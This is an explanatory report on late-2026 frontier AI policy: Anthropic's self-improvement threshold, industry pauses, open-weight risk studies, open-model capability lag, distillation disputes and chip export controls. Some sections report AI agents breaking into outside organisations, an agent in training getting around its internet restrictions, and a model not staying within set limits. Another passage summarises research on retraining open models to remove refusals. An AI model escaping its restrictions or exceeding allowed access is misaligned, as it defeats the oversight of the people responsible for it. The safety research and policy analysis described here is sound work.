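Anthropic revised the definition in July. If AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much, the overall pace of progress does not change and Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. The company argues that the existing trend might then continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The revision also means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold.

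Anthropic made the announcement on 10 November in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation. The previous version had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that Anthropic had relied on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the system card was about a single model and the announcement was about the company's direction.

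METR, an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), using a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold by that date.

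A longer METR study, which Mowshowitz quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

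METR's review is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it covered only one company and one type of risk, so it cannot show whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could also remove confidential information, and it withheld the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. But METR was free to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that information.

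Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The duty to delay applies if no competitor is close, but Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other duty applies only if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic on 18 November for racing towards AI that can build itself. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

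### The pauses of 2026

The summer's incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI discovered on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside separate reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

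OpenAI halted work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI agents had probed US government websites.

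A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

The pause seems to have ended at least partly by November 17, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and another model, Sol, according to Techkoll. A launch normally requires the kind of testing that OpenAI had suspended. But this launch does not show whether OpenAI has resumed all its training or which new safeguards led it to continue.

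### The argument over pace

In June Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that companies could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* listed what was missing: a way for laboratories to confirm that their rivals had stopped, an agreed definition of "too fast", and a body with authority to call a halt.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies start by letting outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then manage the pace of development together, while the United States sought safety agreements with China and kept its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

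Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, ANI reported. Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything in the post. Hassabis had already proposed in July that an industry standards body might coordinate a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

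Zuckerberg's example suggests that companies can slow down on their own when they find a problem. But Meta decided for itself why to delay and when to end the delay. Embedded evaluators could tell outsiders whether a company's reasons were good, although they could not make the company stop.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out the principles for legislation that accompany his proposed waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to Freedom Bunker, he also said Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting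 misuse.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build later ones, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, a difference Reuters noted, according to Parekh (2026). If humans need two or three months to study a model properly, 14 days is too short. Anthropic may think it can't wait that long while its competitors do not wait at all, the same reasoning it used to drop the pause pledge.

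The six-week delay complicates that reasoning, because Anthropic paused even though its competitors were close and had made no matching promise. One company could evidently pause briefly, though Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. Google kept releasing models that autumn, and one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

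Amodei calls his case for staying near the front a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so copying them would not make the race safe. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence its rivals from second place, which weakens the argument for trying to stay first.

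## Does publishing weights raise the risk?

Researchers can test much of what the companies say about open weights. The risk from publishing weights depends on whether a model's safeguards survive modification, how soon open models match the best closed ones, whether attackers or defenders gain more from access, and how much danger open models add to the existing misuse of closed ones.

### Do safeguards survive release?

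OpenAI studied this risk in gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained the model to stop refusing requests, and then to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

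The retrained model complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Retraining did less to improve its dangerous abilities. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on every hacking test and could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

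OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its safety framework. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded gpt-oss-120b also stayed below High, even after the hostile training.

OpenAI could justify the release because the model was fairly weak, even though its safeguards failed. That reasoning will not work for long. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They may have underestimated the model, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack.

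Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from EleutherAI, an open research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

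The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

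A serious weakness of filtering, though, is that the models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. The models were also small by 2026 standards, with less than a hundredth as many weights as Muse Spark Open. And the researchers measured biological knowledge with a multiple-choice exam, which is very different from making a weapon.

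Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without that reduction. The remaining text may have been enough for the model to learn the subject. A developer would probably have to remove nearly all biology-related text, which would make the model less useful to virologists doing legitimate research.

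AE Studio, an AI company, and Anthropic have worked on a method for avoiding this problem. Dario Amodei cited the method in July as a promising way to make open models safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to store most of what they learn from texts on a particular subject, such as virology, in a separate group of weights called a module. A developer could delete the virology module from the version it publishes and keep it in a version for vetted laboratories.

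In their most realistic experiment, they gave a model with 800 million parameters modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and further training on harmful material brought back little of the lost ability. An older method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, failed the same test.

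The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind normal models of the same size when they lost a module. But larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones. If deletion leaves a model as good at virology as a normal model of its size halfway through training, a small model may be harmless, but a frontier model might still be good enough to be dangerous. The researchers have also not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and says it is not sure it ever will.

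The open models that people use have ordinary safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so a copy altered to remove them would probably comply more often.

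This evidence favours Amodei's view that developers can't easily keep guardrails on open models. The signatories of the July letter are also partly right that openness helps people develop safeguards, since O'Brien and colleagues published their models for others to study. To settle the matter, a developer would have to build a filtered or modular model at frontier size and pay independent teams to try to restore what was removed. Hacking would probably be the hardest subject to remove, because it overlaps so much with the ordinary programming that customers pay for.

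### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

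The individual scores are less certain than these averages suggest. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. That overlaps with the range of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, which was released the same week.

UK AISI measured hacking ability separately, by giving models 70 short tasks and having them attack simulated company networks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years' experience. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute reported that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. For most of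 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

| Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
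| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days | Raschka |

CAISI estimates a longer lag in general ability than Epoch AI does. It put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in April it had found an even longer lag for DeepSeek's model (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's use of private tests may explain part of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42 and 80. Developers can train a model on public test questions, sometimes by accident, so the private test is probably the better guide, and Epoch AI's four-month estimate may be too short.

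The best official evidence on a strong open model is the July test of Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which gives an attacker control. The leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

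The other part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result gives little evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against a company with a good security team.

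Kimi K3 was much closer to the leading models on general benchmarks. One plausible but unproven explanation, suggested by The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about exploits.

The later estimates show no steady trend. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* argued that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, mainly because of tighter controls on chips and distillation. But on 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months behind. The estimates vary partly because they use different tests and partly because the gap depends on whether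 a strong open model has just come out.

### What the lag means for a restricted model

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. If open models take four to seven months to catch up, one with similar abilities will appear between early January and early April 2027. A nine-month lag would move that to June. OpenAI's filters and vetting will have no effect on the open model, so they offer only temporary protection. Security teams with access to the closed model can find and fix flaws before the open one appears.

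The catch-up could also take longer, because the estimates come mostly from periods of steadier progress and a sudden jump may be harder to copy. UK AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains in April. In June Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said open models could soon have similar hacking abilities (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). With a lag of four to seven months from April, they would have caught up between August and November. In July Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit test, well below the 57% CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview.

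For many criminals, however, the gap is smaller than in these tests. The testers switched off the filters on the American models to measure the models' full abilities, but the public gets Astra with its filters on. A criminal who can't get round them may already do better with a weaker open model that rarely refuses.

OpenAI argues that frontier safety rules need not cover most open models because they are less capable. The measurements support the claim that open models are less capable, but these models lag by only a few months, so they may soon reach today's danger levels. In July, Demis Hassabis forecast that dangerous hacking abilities could appear in open models within 18 months, and the measurements suggest this may happen well before that period ends. CAISI and UK AISI could answer the question more clearly by running the same private tests on every strong open model, including a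 version without refusals, and publishing which closed model it matches.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Hugging Face is still the strongest example for the letter's claim that defenders need open models. In July, it turned to GLM-5.2 when a closed model's filters blocked its investigation. The Indian Express guessed that the closed model was probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face despite being months behind the frontier, so defenders evidently do not always need the most capable model. But it was useful because it did not refuse to work with attack code, and that would help a criminal just as much. We also can't infer from one well-documented defence how many attackers open models have helped, because attackers rarely publish reports.

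Suppose an open model can find a serious flaw in the software that hospitals use for patient records. The software company can run the model on its own code, find the flaw first and release a fix. But each hospital still has to install the fix, and a criminal with the same model can search for hospitals that haven't. Organisations that patch quickly may end up safer than before, while slower ones may be worse off.

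Price matters too. UK AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. The cost per task was 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower prices let small software projects check much more of their code, but they also let criminals attack many more targets.

The order in which people get access may matter more than whether they get it. If security teams can use a powerful closed model for several months before an open one matches it, they can fix vulnerabilities while attackers still have weaker tools. They lose that head start if a developer publishes its best model immediately. This is an argument for giving vetted defenders early access.

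The evidence on cybersecurity supports the letter's claim that defenders need access to capable models, but it does not show that open access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's view that the opposite is at least as likely is equally unproven. UK AISI could test both claims by adding a defender to its simulated networks, giving both sides the same open model, and comparing the number of successful attacks with and without the model. Researchers could also check whether, after a strong open model comes out, attackers exploit new flaws faster or organisations fix them faster.

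### Attack and defence in biology

If an AI model could really help someone make a pandemic virus, Amodei would almost certainly be right that attackers would gain more than defenders, because defences against a new virus take so long to build. But nobody has established how much practical help a model gives.

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with doctorates on written tests that involve answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. But these tests don't measure whether a person who gets good advice can carry it out in the laboratory, where they still have to keep cells alive and avoid contaminating samples.

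In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of practical laboratory tasks. One group used AI models and the other had only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the whole series. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could already turn a beginner into a competent virologist, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect.

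The trial's main limitation is that the novices used models from mid-2025. Leading models then, such as o3 and Grok 4, scored about 147 on Epoch AI's index. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and GPT-5.5 scored 158. Anyone can now download a model probably stronger than the ones in the trial. The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might lack only the knowledge.

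So the trial does not confirm Amodei's fear, but it is too old to rule that fear out. It gives a reason to prefer his call for testing before release over the letter's standard of "demonstrated harms", because the first demonstrated harm in biology could be a pandemic.

The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with current models and three groups. One would have only the internet, another a closed model with its filters on, and the third the best open model with its refusals removed. If the open-model group did much better than the closed-model group, open weights would be adding to the risk. If the two did equally well, the filters would not be helping much.

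### The added risk over closed models

The signatories are right that closed models can also cause harm, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed. But in both cases the developer could stop the models once it knew what they were doing. It could not have stopped copies running on other people's computers.

People can also trick closed models into giving dangerous help, so Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss on biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse. They used o3's results as a rough upper limit on what a skilled attacker could get from a closed model. The retrained gpt-oss did worse on most of OpenAI's tests, so releasing gpt-oss probably gave such an attacker little new help. Someone who could not get past o3's safeguards would have gained more.

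Theft is harder to assess because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. A foreign intelligence agency that stole the weights of the best American model would have that model at once, without waiting months for an open one, and could remove its refusals. But the agency would probably keep the weights to itself, whereas a published model is available to every criminal group. Keeping weights private therefore protects the public better against criminals than against powerful states. The size of that difference depends on how likely theft is.

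A developer can also compare its model with existing open models. On most biology tests, Wallace and colleagues found another open model that did about as well as gpt-oss, so they concluded that the release would add only a little risk. They did not retrain the rival models, which made those models look weaker and so overstated how much gpt-oss added.

They also warned that small additions can accumulate. If ten companies in turn each published a model two points better at biology than the best open model so far, the tenth would be twenty points better than the model they started from, even though each company could truthfully say it had added little. A release policy therefore needs a fixed limit on dangerous abilities as well as a comparison with rivals.

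The evidence supports OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in 2025 and the signatories' point that closed models are not automatically safe, but it doesn't show that open and closed models are equally risky. To measure the difference for a new model, independent testers would need to retrain it and its open rivals in the same way, then compare the results with what skilled testers can get from a closed version with its filters on.

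How much publishing weights raises the risk also depends on the release. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reported, so another open model that is weaker at hacking would give attackers little extra help. A model as good as July's leading closed models would help them much more, because those models could use about half of the 41 browser flaws to take control, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them.

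## Chinese models, distillation and chip exports

Kimi K3 also turned open weights into a political dispute in Washington, which began before the public could download the model. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. Moonshot AI promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the weights by 27 July, and it kept that promise, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

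### Why the model alarmed officials

Moonshot said Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat every other model in its tests, according to Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3*. Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests AI agents on office work.

Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens from Moonshot. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with DeepSeek's R1, which cost far less than its American rivals. But once Kimi K3's weights were public, other companies could host it and compete on price.

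American businesses were already using Chinese models. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* cited a Nikkei Asia report that Chinese models had accounted for at least 30 per cent of business use every week since February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. That share may overstate their place in the wider market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models.

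On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Officials were also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, which Amodei later opposed.

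### Three proposals with different supporters

| Proposal | Supporters on the record | Opponents or critics |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict American use of Chinese models | None of the main frontier developers | Anthropic, Nvidia, nearly 200 start-ups |
| Punish unauthorised distillation | Anthropic, OpenAI, the Trump administration | The Chinese government; signatories of the open-weights letter want ordinary distillation left alone |
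| Tighten chip exports | Anthropic, OpenAI, members of both parties in Congress | Nvidia |

The start-ups, which had formed the Little Tech Association, wrote to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Next Web reported that the group included the investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, and that it asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. One founder predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under a ban, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). This prediction is hard to check because some of those companies could have switched to American models. Switching would have been harder in July than in October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open.

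Jensen Huang said that American companies shouldn't be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models. An OpenAI executive, whom Semafor did not name, warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. The remark does not indicate which policy the executive wanted.

The reports of lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic also don't specify which restrictions the companies wanted. Three unnamed people told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that executives and investors from the two companies had urged officials to increase restrictions on Chinese open models. That could mean a ban or penalties for distillation. Anthropic publicly opposes a ban. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, criticized "illicit, adversarial distillation", which she called industrial espionage. OpenAI publicly asks for mandatory evaluations of frontier models, and it signed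 the open-weights letter.

Both companies had a commercial reason to worry, and two other unnamed people said that executives feared losing their head start. Anthropic responded partly by cutting prices. On 24 July it released Claude Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 in ability at half the price.

The administration seemed to prefer action against particular Chinese companies or models to a general ban. By 24 July it was defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The two positions are compatible. The Commerce Department's Entity List, the blacklist Bessent had in mind, restricts what American companies can sell to a Chinese developer, but it does not by itself stop American companies from running weights they have already downloaded.

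### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It sends thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, which returns finished programs, often with an explanation of each step. The company runs the programs and discards the ones that fail. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining examples, adjusting the student's weights until it gives similar answers without the teacher.

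Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small-scale example of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Their paper was among more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times.

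The method saves computing power because the student starts from good solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. The company can also reuse each answer in as many rounds of training as it likes without querying the teacher again.

But the company obtains only the teacher's answers, not its weights. The student mostly learns the skills that the questions cover, and its developer still needs a capable starting model and chips to train it. A State Department cable from April said that distilled models can match the originals on selected benchmarks but do not reproduce their full performance. The teacher's filters can also keep some skills out of its answers, which may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

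Amodei thinks distillation cannot make Chinese models better than American ones. That is plausible for distillation alone, but a company that also does good research of its own could improve on what it copied. The Shanghai researchers worried instead that too much distillation would discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### The evidence against Chinese laboratories

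Anthropic has published the most specific figures on distillation. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, breaks down the February figure into more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

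The February figures can't support the claim about Kimi K3, because Fable 5 did not come out until June. Kratsios said only that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. The model had been out for about five weeks when Kimi K3 launched, and export controls had kept it offline for nearly three of those weeks. Moonshot could have collected answers quickly and used them late in training, but it had little time.

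On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and lists the American models each allegedly used. It repeats the claim that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

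Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions of its models, but that would fall outside the stated dates. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, among the models Moonshot distilled.

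The Reuters review is more independent. It shows that Chinese companies and universities distill American models routinely and often openly, but not how much distillation contributed to the strongest Chinese models. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. An outsider would need to see the companies' training data to separate these causes.

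The Chinese embassy in Washington called the July accusation "entirely unfounded". In September it described the agencies' advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot did not immediately respond to reporters on either occasion. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

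Critics object that American developers also built their models on other people's work. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over its articles, and both companies deny the claim. A company that defends training on newspaper articles without permission can't easily argue that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself.

Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts is stronger. It restricts the use of Claude to train competing systems without permission, and OpenAI has similar terms. Customers who accept those terms and then evade them have broken a contract, however courts rule in the newspapers' copyright cases. Copyright may help the developers less, because US law generally protects only what people write.

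The security agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would spoil the stolen training data, but wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing it.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips

Anthropic's case for export controls depends on how important computing power is. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. This small lag could mean that chips matter less than Amodei thinks. The article's explanation is that Chinese developers make up for the shortage by using American chips and the answers of American models.

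Kratsios supported that explanation when he said that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". But Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Hindustan Times. If so, China can build a strong model without Nvidia chips. That would not refute Amodei's claim that China could not build *more powerful* models than the United States without American chips.

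Nvidia argues that export controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, develops the argument. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears the same for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Customers who build on Huawei's chips may also adopt Chinese software, and American chipmakers would lose revenue that pays for research.

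Huawei's growth fits this account but does not prove it, because the Chinese government may want domestic chips whatever Washington allows. Events in 2026 did not test the idea well. In January the Commerce Department began to review sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Some shipped in July, but a Commerce official called the quantity "trivial", and Nvidia later stopped the sales.

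Each company would profit from the policy it favours. Export controls hold back Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors, and could leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic. Looser controls would give Nvidia a large market. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his 2025 bill to give American customers first claim on AI chips.

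### What the government had done by December

The government had threatened distillers more than it had punished them. In October it sanctioned a Chinese venture firm, MiraclePlus, for allegedly funding a start-up founded by a former Google engineer. A court had convicted the engineer of stealing more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, so the case involved document theft rather than distillation. The government does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot or banned American businesses from using Chinese models by early December.

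A 2023 rule barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a Chinese company, but it did not expressly mention renting them. Chinese developers could therefore rent time on chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

A new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers normally use far more than that to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries also require a licence, which is directly relevant to the alleged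 Moonshot servers.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department now appears to claim authority over such rentals without the new law.

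Congress could remove some of that doubt through the annual defence bill. Support for chip controls grew in November, when Huang resigned for 11 days during a scandal that involved Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the defence bill, Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks:

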